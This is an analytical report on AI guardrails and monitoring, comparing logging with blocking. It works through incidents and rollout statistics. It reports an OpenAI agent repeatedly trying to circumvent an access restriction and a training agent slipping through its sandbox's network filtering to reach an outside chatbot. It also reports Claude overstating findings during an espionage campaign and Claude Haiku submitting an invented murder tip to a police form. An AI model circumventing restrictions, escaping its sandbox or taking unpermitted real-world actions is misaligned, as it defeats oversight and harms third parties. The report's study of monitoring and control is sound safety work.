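The clearest benefit of logging was fewer repeat incidents. In one session, an agent was denied access to something and tried several times to get around the restriction before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI concluded that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. If a guardrail had blocked each attempt and nobody had investigated the cause, the faulty instructions would have stayed in place.

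The monitor was much weaker at limiting harm within a session, because the 30 minutes started only when the session ended. If an agent worked for three hours and did damage in the first few minutes, the review could come almost three and a half hours later. OpenAI wanted to shorten the delay, and suggested that the monitor might eventually check actions before the agent takes them. It could then block violations as well as log them.

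### Stopping an agent in time

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 20 incident in which an agent in training found a gap in its sandbox's network filtering and started sending questions to an outside chatbot. An OpenAI monitor raised an alert roughly 12 minutes after the first question got through, and a staff member acknowledged it within another three minutes. The run should have stopped automatically at that point, but it continued until staff shut it down manually, about two and a half hours after the alert.

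The agent therefore had outside access for about 160 minutes. Detecting the access in one minute instead of 12 would have shortened that time by only 7 percent, while automatically stopping the agent when the alert fired would have shortened it by more than 90 percent.

In August, OpenAI had announced a rule that should prevent such delays. According to eWeek, OpenAI halts the process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. The September run continued for five times that long after its alert, so the rule either didn't yet apply to it or failed. The design is still sensible, because the agent stops after half an hour if nobody reads the flag, whereas with an ordinary log it would continue. A deployer can then tolerate some unread flags, but will lose work whenever a false alarm comes in and nobody is available to clear it.

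OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and has since described a central system for stopping them. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the Control Room itself goes down. An agent that makes two requests a second could send another 70 in that time, and the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide. OpenAI has removed the human decision for one kind of violation. If one of its most capable research models reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

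A quick stop is easier to justify when a mistaken one does little harm. For agents that work on long tasks, OpenAI describes a monitor that pauses the session and asks the user to review what the agent has been doing. If it was a false alarm, the user lets the agent continue after a short interruption. But customers using the monitor through OpenAI's API have no general way to resume a conversation once the monitor stops it, so a false alarm can prevent them from finishing the task.

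Stopping an agent doesn't undo its earlier actions. OpenAI tells API customers that an action may be complete before the monitor flags a concern. Even when an alert confirms that OpenAI has registered a block, the agent may not have stopped, so customers have to check their own records. OpenAI advises them to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

### An espionage campaign found through monitoring

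Monitoring revealed one of the most serious known misuses of an AI agent, but only after the attackers had stolen data. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

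In those intrusions, the agent had collected passwords and other credentials, moved through the victims' networks and extracted data. There was also evidence that the group had passed its continuing access to other teams. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

The attack moved much faster than a typical log review. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness, exploit it and explore the network behind it, with two to ten minutes of human work. In another, it took two to six hours to get into a database, copy the contents and sort them by value. A security team that reviewed its flags each morning could easily have found that the data had been stolen the day before.

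After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent. It banned accounts as it identified them, so some of the group's accounts may have kept working for part of that time. It also notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems to detect such campaigns earlier.

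The response helped, though Anthropic doesn't estimate how many intrusions it prevented. The bans ended the group's use of those accounts, and a victim who knew about the intrusion could change its passwords and remove any hidden accounts the attackers had created. But nobody could take back the stolen data, and a ban on Claude accounts didn't stop teams that already had access by other means. We also can't conclude that the monitoring saved the 20 or more targets the group failed to breach. Some of those attacks probably failed on their own, since Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work.

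Blocking individual requests might not have worked better, because each task looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Some violations become visible only across many requests, so a deployer needs a record of those requests to find them. In this case the record protected people because Anthropic used it to block accounts and warn victims.

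### Which harms a log can handle

How much a late response helps depends on when the harm happens and whether anyone can reverse it. Suppose a leaked password would cause $1,000 of harm, spread evenly over ten hours. Changing the password after two hours prevents $800 of it. If an attacker instead copies everything of value in the first ten minutes, the same response prevents nothing.

| Harm | What people can do afterwards | Is a log enough? |
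|---|---|---|
| A bad draft | Correct it or throw it away | Yes, if someone reads the draft before using it |
| A reversible file change | Restore the earlier version | Usually, if someone notices before other work depends on it |
| A leaked password or access key | Replace it and check what it was used for | Only if they replace it before an attacker uses it |
| A leaked medical record or trade secret | Warn those affected and limit further spread | No |
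| A deleted database | Restore a backup | Only if a recent backup works and the company can afford the interruption |
| Dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon | Ban the user and alert the authorities | No |

A backup makes a deleted database recoverable, but rarely without loss. If the last backup ran at midnight and an agent deletes the database at five in the afternoon, 17 hours of changes are gone. If restoring the rest takes three hours and each hour offline costs $10,000, the company also loses $30,000, even if someone reads the flag immediately. The agent may also have permission to delete the backups. Before relying on a log, a deployer should test a restoration and make sure the agent can't delete the backups.

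File changes can be harder to reverse than they look. In the benchmark of ambiguous tasks described earlier, agents sometimes cancelled jobs by editing the file that listed them. Restoring the file is easy, but the work the jobs would have done in the meantime may be lost. Before deciding that a log is enough, a deployer should ask what else a change will affect.

Dangerous knowledge is the hardest case for logging. Once someone has read the instructions for a weapon, nothing the deployer does can make them forget. A log could help the police find that person before they act on the instructions, but only if the deployer notices quickly, knows who the user is and can persuade the police to investigate. That is a lot to depend on when the possible harm is a mass killing, so blocking can be reasonable for biology questions even with a high false-positive rate.

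A log can be enough for minor harms, even irreversible ones. Suppose a shop's chatbot would give one customer a day a rude answer for 100 days. The shop can't take back the answers, but if it reads the log and fixes the chatbot after three days, it prevents 97 of the 100. The deployer has to be willing to accept the first few violations, which is usually not the case when a violation means deleting a database or publishing a medical record.

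These differences also affect which flags to review first when time is limited. Reviewing flags about passwords quickly can prevent most of the harm, while reviewing last week's data theft mostly helps prevent the next one. A reviewer who ranks flags by severity alone may start with the cases where the least harm can still be prevented.

### Whether people change their behaviour when they know about the log

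A log might also prevent violations by making people who know about it more careful. None of the experiments covered so far tested this directly by telling some AI users, but not others, that someone would review their requests. Their results still give reasons not to rely on this effect.

Most testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands approved the dangerous command even though they knew someone was evaluating them. They might have done worse if they had thought nobody was watching. Asking online workers not to use AI had only a small effect, but a credible threat of detection might have had a larger one.

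Workers who know about a log can avoid it by switching to a personal account, as some do when they face a ban. A drop in logged violations is therefore weak evidence that logging deters them.

Logging may not deter determined attackers. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic publicly described catching another hacker who used Claude, yet in mid-September it found the espionage group using Claude too. The group may have started before that report came out, or may have expected to finish before anyone noticed. A ban is also a much smaller threat to attackers who can open new accounts than dismissal is to an employee.

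Deterrence also works only on deliberate violations. A log won't stop an employee who hasn't noticed the bank details in a spreadsheet, or an agent that misunderstands its instructions. In the worked example, if nobody reviews the flags, the log would have to deter about 76 percent of violations before logging became cheaper than blocking. If half the violations are mistakes, the log can deter at most 50 percent, which is too few.

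Any deterrent effect probably also depends on someone reviewing the log. Employees who break a rule for months and never hear about it can reasonably conclude that nobody reads it. A deployer who can't read every flag could follow up a random sample and tell staff about it. If it followed up 5 percent of flags, someone who set off a flag every working day would hear about it after a month on average, but someone who leaked a single file would have a 95 percent chance of hearing nothing.

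## Recorded violations that were not stopped

In three public cases, a company had a record of a warning sign or a violation but did not respond effectively. According to a lawsuit, OpenAI's software flagged a suicidal teenager's messages for months but never ended a conversation. OpenAI's staff reviewed and banned the ChatGPT account of someone who later killed eight people, but did not tell the police. An Anthropic model sent the police a false tip about a murder, and Anthropic took ten weeks to notice.

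### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide with Adam for months and gave him information about methods, and that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image for signs of self-harm.

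By the parents' count, the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm. It scored 181 of them above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The parents allege that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent the messages to a human reviewer, but chose not to use these measures for suicide and self-harm.

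If these allegations are right, the software detected the danger many times, and the failure was that no person or program had the job of responding to the flags. Even light review would probably have reached this account. If staff had read a random tenth of all messages scoring above 90 percent, they would have had a 91 percent chance of reading at least one of the 23.

OpenAI could not have had people read every flag. The parents cite OpenAI documentation that puts the software's accuracy at up to 99.8 percent. If the software wrongly flags 0.2 percent of harmless messages, 500 million harmless messages would produce a million false flags. Counting flags per account would leave far fewer cases to review. At 300 messages a day, roughly the rate the parents report for April, a user who sent only harmless messages would collect about four false flags a week, compared with Raine's 20 or more.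 Some harmless users would still stand out, such as a novelist writing about depression, but a reviewer could clear many of them quickly.

The software apparently missed the most urgent message. On his last night, Raine sent ChatGPT a photograph of his preparations, which his parents allege the software scored at 0 percent for self-harm risk. Even in blocking mode, a guardrail relying on that score would have let the image through. Yet ChatGPT's reply, as the parents quote it, drew on the conversation and acknowledged what he was asking about. A check that read the conversation along with the image might therefore have caught the danger.

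OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long conversations. The parents point to OpenAI's test results for GPT-4o, the model Raine used. It scored 100 percent on a self-harm test that apparently used single prompts, but 73.5 percent when the test used conversations with several turns. A separate check therefore matters most in long conversations, where the model's own refusals are least reliable.

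### OpenAI's reply and what might have helped

In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a ruling or a trial date, so a court may not have tested either side's account.

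Both accounts of ChatGPT's behaviour could be true. Even Raine's parents say it expressed concern when he mentioned suicide and then continued the discussion. One hundred directions to seek help would be about one for every four flagged messages, so OpenAI did more than log the danger. But a direction to seek help leaves the next step to the person in crisis, and another one is unlikely to be enough for someone who has received dozens and is still sending messages about suicide.

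Raine's parents argue that OpenAI could have ended the conversations because ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted books. That shows OpenAI could build a block, but not that ending these conversations would have been safe. A user who is refused the text of a book loses little, but Raine, according to the complaint, had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". Cutting him off might have led him to confide in someone else, or it might have left him without anyone to talk to.

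The parents allege that OpenAI used to have ChatGPT refuse outright when users raised self-harm, but in May 2024 told it instead to let users feel heard and never to quit the conversation. They see the change as an attempt to keep people using the product. Staying in the conversation can also be a reasonable way to support someone, but then it is especially important not to give them dangerous information. A guardrail could have blocked that information and let the rest of the conversation continue. Raine might have found the same information elsewhere, so this block alone might not have saved him.

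The complaint contains stronger evidence for having a person contact the family. The parents quote a message in which Raine wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and try to stop him. They allege that ChatGPT urged him to keep that sign hidden. A trained person who read the exchange could have alerted his family, who could then have tried to stop him, though nobody can know whether that would have worked. Contacting the family can put some teenagers at risk, for example when a parent is violent, so the decision needs more judgement than an automatic alert can provide. Some laws now require chatbot companies to have a procedure for users in crisis.

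The parents say OpenAI's role would have stayed hidden if they had not searched their son's devices after his death. During the months when somebody could still have helped, OpenAI had a record of his flags, and his family did not know about it.

### Tumbler Ridge

Ali reports in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account belonging to the shooter about eight months earlier.

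O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the case in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the account, and OpenAI sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI banned the account in June 2025. It did not contact the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

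Most of the process therefore worked. OpenAI's software detected the account, people read the flag, and they could have referred it to the police, who would have had eight months to act. The weak point was the referral threshold. A person can be dangerous long before they name a target or a date, but under that threshold OpenAI could do nothing stronger in such a case than ban the account.

The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who open new accounts, but it did not learn about the second account until the shooter's name became public after the attack. OpenAI then gave that account to the police. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a media report alleging that ChatGPT gave the shooter advice about weapon accessories and engaged in violent fantasies in the months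 before the attack. If the report is accurate and those exchanges came after June 2025, the shooter had them on another account despite the ban.

The ban may also have made it harder for OpenAI to find the evidence it was waiting for. A user still planning an attack may later reveal a target or a date, but a banned account has no later conversations to read. Leaving the account open to watch it would have been hard to defend if ChatGPT had then helped with the attack. When a company bans someone over possible violence, it should probably assume it won't get more evidence and decide whether to make a referral on that basis.

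O'Leary's letter sets out several changes:

- Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases.
- OpenAI can refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.
- It promised direct contacts with Canadian police.
- It promised to get better at detecting banned users who return.
- It will periodically reassess the thresholds of the software that looks for potential violence.

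O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. This is easier to say in hindsight, but the letter dates the work with outside experts to "several months ago", so that work probably began before the shooting. If the looser criteria were also in force before the shooting, OpenAI might have caught the case by applying them to accounts it had already banned. A deployer that changes its threshold should recheck recent cases that fell just short of the old one.

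We don't know what the police would have done with a referral in June 2025. They might have found weapons, started regular contact with the shooter, or concluded that they had no grounds to act. Their investigation was still active in July 2026, according to *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation* (Hitchins, 2026). That article gives the number of dead as nine, perhaps counting the shooter. In September, British Columbia announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in California for failing to notify the police of threats (*Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI*, Rossland Telegraph, 2026). Its attorney general also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (*B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, iNFOnews.ca, 2026).

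### Where to set the threshold for telling the police

The obvious lesson of Tumbler Ridge is to report more users, but a lower threshold will also report more innocent ones. People write crime fiction, make angry jokes and describe violent thoughts that they will never act on. An invented example shows how quickly their numbers can grow. Suppose a company's reviewers look at 100,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten belong to people who will later attack someone:

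| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred to the police | 200 | 5,000 |
| Future attackers among them | 3 | 8 |
| Other people among them | 197 | 4,992 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 1.5% | 0.16% |

With the loose threshold, the company refers five more future attackers to the police and 4,795 more people who would have hurt nobody, or 959 for each additional attacker. If the police prevent one in five of the attacks they hear about, the company refers about 4,800 innocent people for each additional attack prevented.

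Many people would accept that trade if a referral meant a short, polite conversation and the attack would have killed eight people. But a police visit can frighten or humiliate someone, and it can go badly wrong when the person is in a mental health crisis. At four hours each, the 4,800 extra referrals would also take 19,200 hours of police time, about the annual work of ten full-time officers. If most reports turn out to be useless, officers may start to treat new ones as routine.

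A low threshold could also drive away the people OpenAI is trying to find. Someone who expects ChatGPT to report violent thoughts may describe them to a chatbot that nobody monitors, or stop talking about them. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has to weigh users' privacy against public safety, and that hundreds of millions of people use its products. OpenAI has a business interest in reassuring those users, but privacy and public safety would conflict even without that interest.

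A company can improve on the choice in the table by reviewing the extra cases more carefully. Suppose trained specialists review the 5,000 accounts flagged by the loose threshold, clearing 90 percent of the innocent users and mistakenly clearing one of the eight future attackers. The police would receive about 506 referrals, including seven attackers. OpenAI's use of behavioural experts partly follows this approach, although the letter gives no figures for how many cases they assess or how often they are right.

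The company also has options besides banning a user or calling the police. A crisis worker could contact someone whose messages are alarming but vague, or the company could recheck a banned user's case after a few weeks. These steps do less harm than a police visit when the suspicion is wrong, so they require less evidence.

How much a company knew also matters in later disputes over whether it should have called the police. In a separate lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI maintains that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and was not obliged to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is harder for OpenAI to claim it could not have known about Tumbler Ridge, because its own reviewers had read the account and considered a referral. A company could conclude that it is safer for it not to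 review flags at all, but that would leave potential victims worse off, so a sensible rule should not reward it.

### The false murder tip

The third case involved an agent and apparently caused little harm. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude used the site's form to submit an invented tip about seeing someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page.

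Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its own test logs. The record existed the whole time, but Anthropic did not notice what it contained and act on it in time. The police called the delay unacceptable.

The receiving site's spam filter kept the tip from the detectives. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. Officials did not explain why it went to spam. A false tip with different wording, or on a site with a weaker filter, might have reached an investigator, who could have wasted time on it for up to 81 days before Anthropic's warning arrived.

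Unlike a suicide or a shooting, this harm was easy to reverse for a while. If Anthropic had reviewed the test the next morning and called the police, it would almost certainly have prevented any damage, even without the spam filter. Logging could have been enough, but only if someone reviewed the logs within hours or days.

Blocking would have been simpler if the guardrail had the right rule. Anthropic had forbidden Claude to open or log in to accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or make destructive submissions, but ABC News quotes the company's admission that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A guardrail that enforced only the named prohibitions might have let the tip through, because blocking it would have required someone to recognise a false witness statement as destructive. A rule against submitting any form on a live website would have stopped it.

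Such a broad rule would be impractical in most products, because an office agent that can't submit forms is not much use. During a test, it does little harm. If a wrongful block wastes ten cents of computing and a false police tip wastes $500 of a detective's time, blocking is worthwhile when more than about one in 5,000 blocked submissions would have caused that harm. Anthropic could still have gotten the information it wanted from the test, because software can record what a model tries to submit without sending it.

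A clearer instruction might not have been enough. Fortune describes a separate incident in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms among four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the cases Anthropic has identified as "minimal". Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic afterwards cut off web access in all its internal tests. The cutoff prevents this whole class of harm while it lasts, but it also stops Anthropic from testing its models on live websites.

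### Why failures are easier to find than successes

These cases became public because something went wrong. When a reviewer reads a flag, a crisis worker calls and the teenager survives, there is usually no lawsuit or news story. Suppose one company faces 100 serious threats and its reviewers prevent 90, while another faces ten and prevents none. Each has ten public failures, so someone who reads only the news will think they are equally bad at responding.

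Some failures also remain unknown. If the Raines had not searched their son's devices, his case would not be known. The Philadelphia police learned about the false tip only because Anthropic checked its records and reported what it found. A company that never checked its logs would have had a cleaner reputation after the same incident. The number of public cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often logs fail, and using it to compare companies can be misleading.

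We can't tell from the three cases how well the flags predicted harm either. Raine had 377 flags and died, but we don't know how many other users had a similar number and survived. If there were 50,000 such users, a rule that alerted a family after the hundredth flag would contact many families whose children were not about to die. Some of those families would still welcome the call, because a child can need help without being close to death.

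OpenAI and other companies could answer part of this by publishing how many flags of each kind they raise, how many of those people review, how long they take to respond and what action they take. OpenAI could also ask police forces what they found when they followed up on users it referred under its new criteria but would not have referred under the old ones. The looser threshold would look well worth having if officers found a weapon or a written plan in one case in 20, and much worse if they found nothing in 1,000 cases.

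Even then, some uncertainty would remain, because a prevented attack looks much like a false alarm. If the police visit someone and nothing happens afterwards, the visit may have stopped an attack, or the person may never have planned one.

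## Moving a rule from logging to blocking

Deployers rarely know how often a new guardrail rule will flag legitimate work, so they usually run it in logging mode first and start blocking once the results look good enough. This trial helps them count false positives but is a poor way to count missed violations, and some rules stay in logging mode for years.

### The steps of a rollout

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes how PayPal introduces new controls on its AI gateway, which more than 12,000 developers use. New controls start in logging mode, so administrators can see whom a limit would affect before it blocks anyone. PayPal also runs pilots, in which a control applies only to certain groups of staff until a fixed date, and administrators can make exceptions.

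Most of these controls limit spending or access to particular models, so there is little doubt about whether someone has broken one. A rule that relies on a classifier needs more checking:

1. Run the rule in logging mode on real traffic.
2. Label a sample of the events it flags and a sample of those it doesn't.
3. Choose the score at which the rule acts.
4. Block for a small share of users.
5. Give those users a way to appeal.
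6. Extend the block to everyone, or go back to logging.

The trial needs real traffic because precision measured on a test set doesn't carry over to deployment. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) warns of this for the 73 percent precision it measured on a deliberately difficult test set.

The labels let the deployer compare cut-offs. Suppose that in a month of logging, a cut-off of 0.5 produces 4,000 false flags and 83 true ones, while a cut-off of 0.8 produces 600 false flags and 70 true ones. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 would let through 13 more violations, costing $13,000 at the worked example's $1,000 each, but would avoid 3,400 wrongful blocks, saving $17,000 at $5 each. The higher cut-off is therefore better. The deployer should confirm this on a later week of traffic, because the cut-off that best fits one month's data will usually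 do a little worse on new data.

When blocking starts, it should cover a share of users rather than a share of requests. If the guardrail enforces the rule on a random 5 percent of requests, anyone it stops can retry with a 95 percent chance of getting through. Email has a similar setting that applies a policy against forged messages to only a percentage of them. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) advises against using it because an attacker can send more emails.

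If the chosen users' agents take 50,000 actions in a month, the classifier from the worked example would wrongly block about 200 of them and correctly block about four. That month would be enough to learn how wrongful blocks affect people, but four or so correct blocks are too few to measure how well the rule stops violations.

Appeals reveal only some wrongful blocks, because many people won't bother to appeal. If reviewers uphold 40 appeals and a separate check of the blocked requests finds 200 wrongful blocks, only one in five wrongful blocks led to an upheld appeal. The deployer can then multiply later counts of upheld appeals by five to roughly estimate the number of wrongful blocks, as long as people stay equally willing to appeal.

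The deployer also needs a quick way to turn the rule off, even during the logging stage. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes a new firewall rule that Cloudflare released in logging mode. The rule couldn't block anything, but the servers still had to run it, and it contained a search pattern that used up their processing power. Websites that relied on Cloudflare went down worldwide for 27 minutes. Staff decided to switch off the whole firewall, but the outage had locked them out of the control panel, so they had to use a backup route that few of them had practised.

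Cloudflare normally released software to its own employees first, then to a few customers, then to everyone. It had exempted firewall rules from this process so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. After the outage it decided to release rules in stages too, but kept a faster process for rules against attacks already under way.

### How many events a trial needs

If a rule wrongly flags a share p of legitimate events, the chance that it flags none of n independent legitimate events is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so a deployer who sees no false positives in n legitimate events can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. To show with the same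 confidence that a false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent, a deployer needs about 3,000 legitimate events with no false positives.

A good rule can easily fail that test. If the true rate is 0.05 percent, half the limit, the chance of getting through 3,000 events without a false positive is only 22 percent. A larger trial can allow for a few:

| False positives in the trial | Legitimate events needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
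|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

With 17,000 events and up to ten false positives allowed, the same rule would pass 76 percent of the time. The deployer has to choose the size of the trial in advance, because a deployer who keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look good will approve too many bad rules.

This part of the trial takes little labelling. Violations are rare, so nearly every event is legitimate, and reviewers only have to read the flagged events to count the false positives.

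The calculation also assumes that the trial resembles normal use. *BACGUARD* (2026) tested a guard that stops people from reaching parts of a web application they aren't allowed to use. The guard blocked none of 1,732 legitimate requests, and the paper gives an upper bound of 0.22 percent on the false positive rate, compared with 0.17 percent from the rule of three. But a program generated those requests. In a separate test, a real browser reached parts of the application that the generated requests had missed, so the guard might still block legitimate requests from real users.

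Events are often not independent. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a check for false but plausible text in the reports that an AI agent system produces. On its first day in logging mode, a signal meant to detect repeated filler text wrongly flagged star ratings that about ten content sources shared, and it would have done so every day. Thousands of events from one department might not include such a case, even if a single report from another department would. A trial should therefore cover every group of users and last long enough to include occasional work, such as closing the quarterly accounts.

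Wu fixed the error and then logged 26 days without a flag. If we treat each day as one event, the check could still raise a false alarm on up to about 11 percent of days. Wu had written the criteria for ending the trial before looking at the data, because people who build a check usually want it to succeed. Under the criteria, a check with no flags could go live, so Wu let its flags affect quality scores and alert a person. The check raised no flags in the next 12 days of data either. Wu reported its precision as undefined because there were no flags to judge right or wrong.

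### Why flagged events can't reveal misses

A missed violation produces no flag, so reading the flags can't show how many violations the rule missed. In the worked example, the classifier caught 83 of 100 violations in a million actions. If it had caught 83 of 1,000 instead, the flags could look the same.

Reading a random sample of unflagged actions can reveal misses, but inefficiently. The 17 missed violations are spread among almost 996,000 unflagged actions, so a reviewer who reads 3,000 of them has only a 5 percent chance of finding any. If the reviewer finds none, the rule of three implies that violations probably make up less than 0.1 percent of unflagged actions. That still allows for nearly 1,000 misses, in which case the classifier would be catching only about 8 percent of violations.

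If one event in 10,000 is a real violation, a deployer needs about 500,000 events to see 50 violations. If nobody knows which events are violations, reading every event at one minute each takes about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Even then, if the rule caught 40 of the 50, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 percent.

Deployers can find more misses by reading more of the events that scored just below the cut-off, where misses are probably more common. They can also check whether the rule flagged violations that staff reported separately, or plant artificial violations and count how many it catches. But planted violations only include types that somebody has thought of. Wu's check caught all six historical failures that its signals were designed to catch, but none of four new kinds. Of 24 past incidents in the system, 16 had left no trace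 in the text that the check reads, so it would have missed them at any cut-off.

### What a logging trial can't measure

A logging trial blocks nobody, so the deployer can't learn from it how people or agents react to a block. The deployer still has to guess the cost rule's d, the share of harm that reappears elsewhere.

The number of flags in an agent's log can also differ from the number of blocks the rule would produce. Suppose an agent in logging mode deletes a colleague's files one by one, and the rule flags all 40 deletions. In blocking mode, the agent might stop after the first refusal, producing one block, or it might keep trying different commands and produce 100.

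Attackers have no reason to change their method in logging mode, because their requests go through. Once the rule blocks them, they can reword the request and try again. If a classifier misses 17 percent of violations and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries five versions has a 61 percent chance of getting at least one through. The catch rate from the logging trial would then make the rule look much safer than it is.

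Airbnb's website is an older example of a long trial that didn't prevent trouble. Websites can give browsers a content security policy, which lists the places a page may load scripts from and makes it harder for attackers to insert their own. In report-only mode, the browser reports violations but still loads the scripts. Roth, Barron and colleagues reconstructed Airbnb's rollout from archived pages in *Complex Security Policy?*. The company started in this mode in November 2014, began enforcing its policy on May 1, 2015, and turned it off eight days later. The archive doesn't show why, but more than five months of reports apparently hadn't prepared the company for enforcement. The policy returned later that month but allowed scripts from any site with a secure connection. Airbnb didn't settle on enforcing a limited list until March 2018.

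### Rules that never leave logging mode

A rule can also stay in logging mode long after the deployer has learned what it needs to know. There seems to be no published count of AI guardrails stuck this way. Wu mentions that useful checks in the same AI system had earlier stayed in logging mode out of caution, but that is one small system. Much better data is available for three older security controls.

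Web application firewalls screen requests to websites for attacks. ImmuniWeb's *Why WAFs are Going Wrong* (2019) reports a survey by the Ponemon Institute in which 43 percent of organisations used these firewalls only to generate alerts. The survey covered 595 US organisations and was released through a security vendor, according to Help Net Security's *Organizations dissatisfied with WAFs ineffective protection, time-consuming management, high cost*. Attacks had got past the firewalls of 86 percent of organisations. Alert-only use, which ImmuniWeb suggests as the explanation, can be only part of it, because even if attacks got past the firewalls of every alert-only organisation, they also got past those of at least three quarters of the others.

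Content security policies more often failed to move from logging to blocking. Roth and colleagues studied 10,000 popular websites from 2012 to 2018 and found 449 that had tested restrictions on content in report-only mode. Only 130 of them, or 29 percent, later enforced such restrictions, and more than half never enforced a policy of any kind.

Some of those sites were probably right to stop, since the reports may have shown that enforcement would break their pages. Another 86 dropped the restrictions on content but enforced simpler rules, such as requiring secure connections. An AI deployer can split a rule in the same way, for example by blocking messages that contain a full card number and only logging those that discuss a customer's finances.

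Even enforced policies didn't always provide much protection. At the end of the study, almost 90 percent of the enforced policies on scripts contained a setting that largely defeated their purpose. A deployer under pressure to start blocking can make the same mistake by loosening a rule to avoid complaints until it blocks almost nothing.

The largest figures come from email. The owner of an internet domain can publish a policy, known as DMARC, asking other mail servers to deliver messages that falsely claim to come from that domain as usual, send them to the spam folder or reject them. The owner can also ask for reports in each case. In April 2025, Länge and colleagues checked the 100,000 most popular domains and found about 55,000 with a valid policy. Of those policies, 51.2 percent gave recipients no protection. For 15.5 percent, the owner hadn't asked for reports either, so the policy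 neither blocked forged messages nor produced reports of them.

Another 19,625 domains gave no protection but asked for reports, the setting Länge and colleagues recommend for a trial. Eight months later, about 11 percent of these had moved to sending all forged mail to spam or rejecting it. At that rate, half of them would still be in logging mode after almost four years. More recent counts use different samples but show similar results. Report URI's *10 Years of Web Security* (2026) found that 51.4 percent of nearly 400,000 sites with a policy were still only monitoring.

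One reason may be that Google, Yahoo and Microsoft require organisations that send a lot of email to publish a policy, but accept one in logging mode, which takes no action. A customer or regulator who only requires an AI company to "have a guardrail" could likewise end up with one that logs but never blocks.

### What a deadline can do

In October 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security's *BOD 18-01* ordered civilian federal agencies to monitor for forged email and then reject it. Agencies had 30 days to write a plan, 90 days to start monitoring and a year to start rejecting forged mail, and they had to report their progress every month.

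Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018) reports that fewer than 10 percent of federal domains rejected forged mail at the start and at least 74 percent did a year later. Proofpoint's *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline* used a stricter count and found that 60.5 percent of 1,311 domains met the email requirements on the final day. Both companies sell email security. By either count, a large minority of domains missed the deadline, but the change was much faster than the 11 percent in eight months among popular domains.

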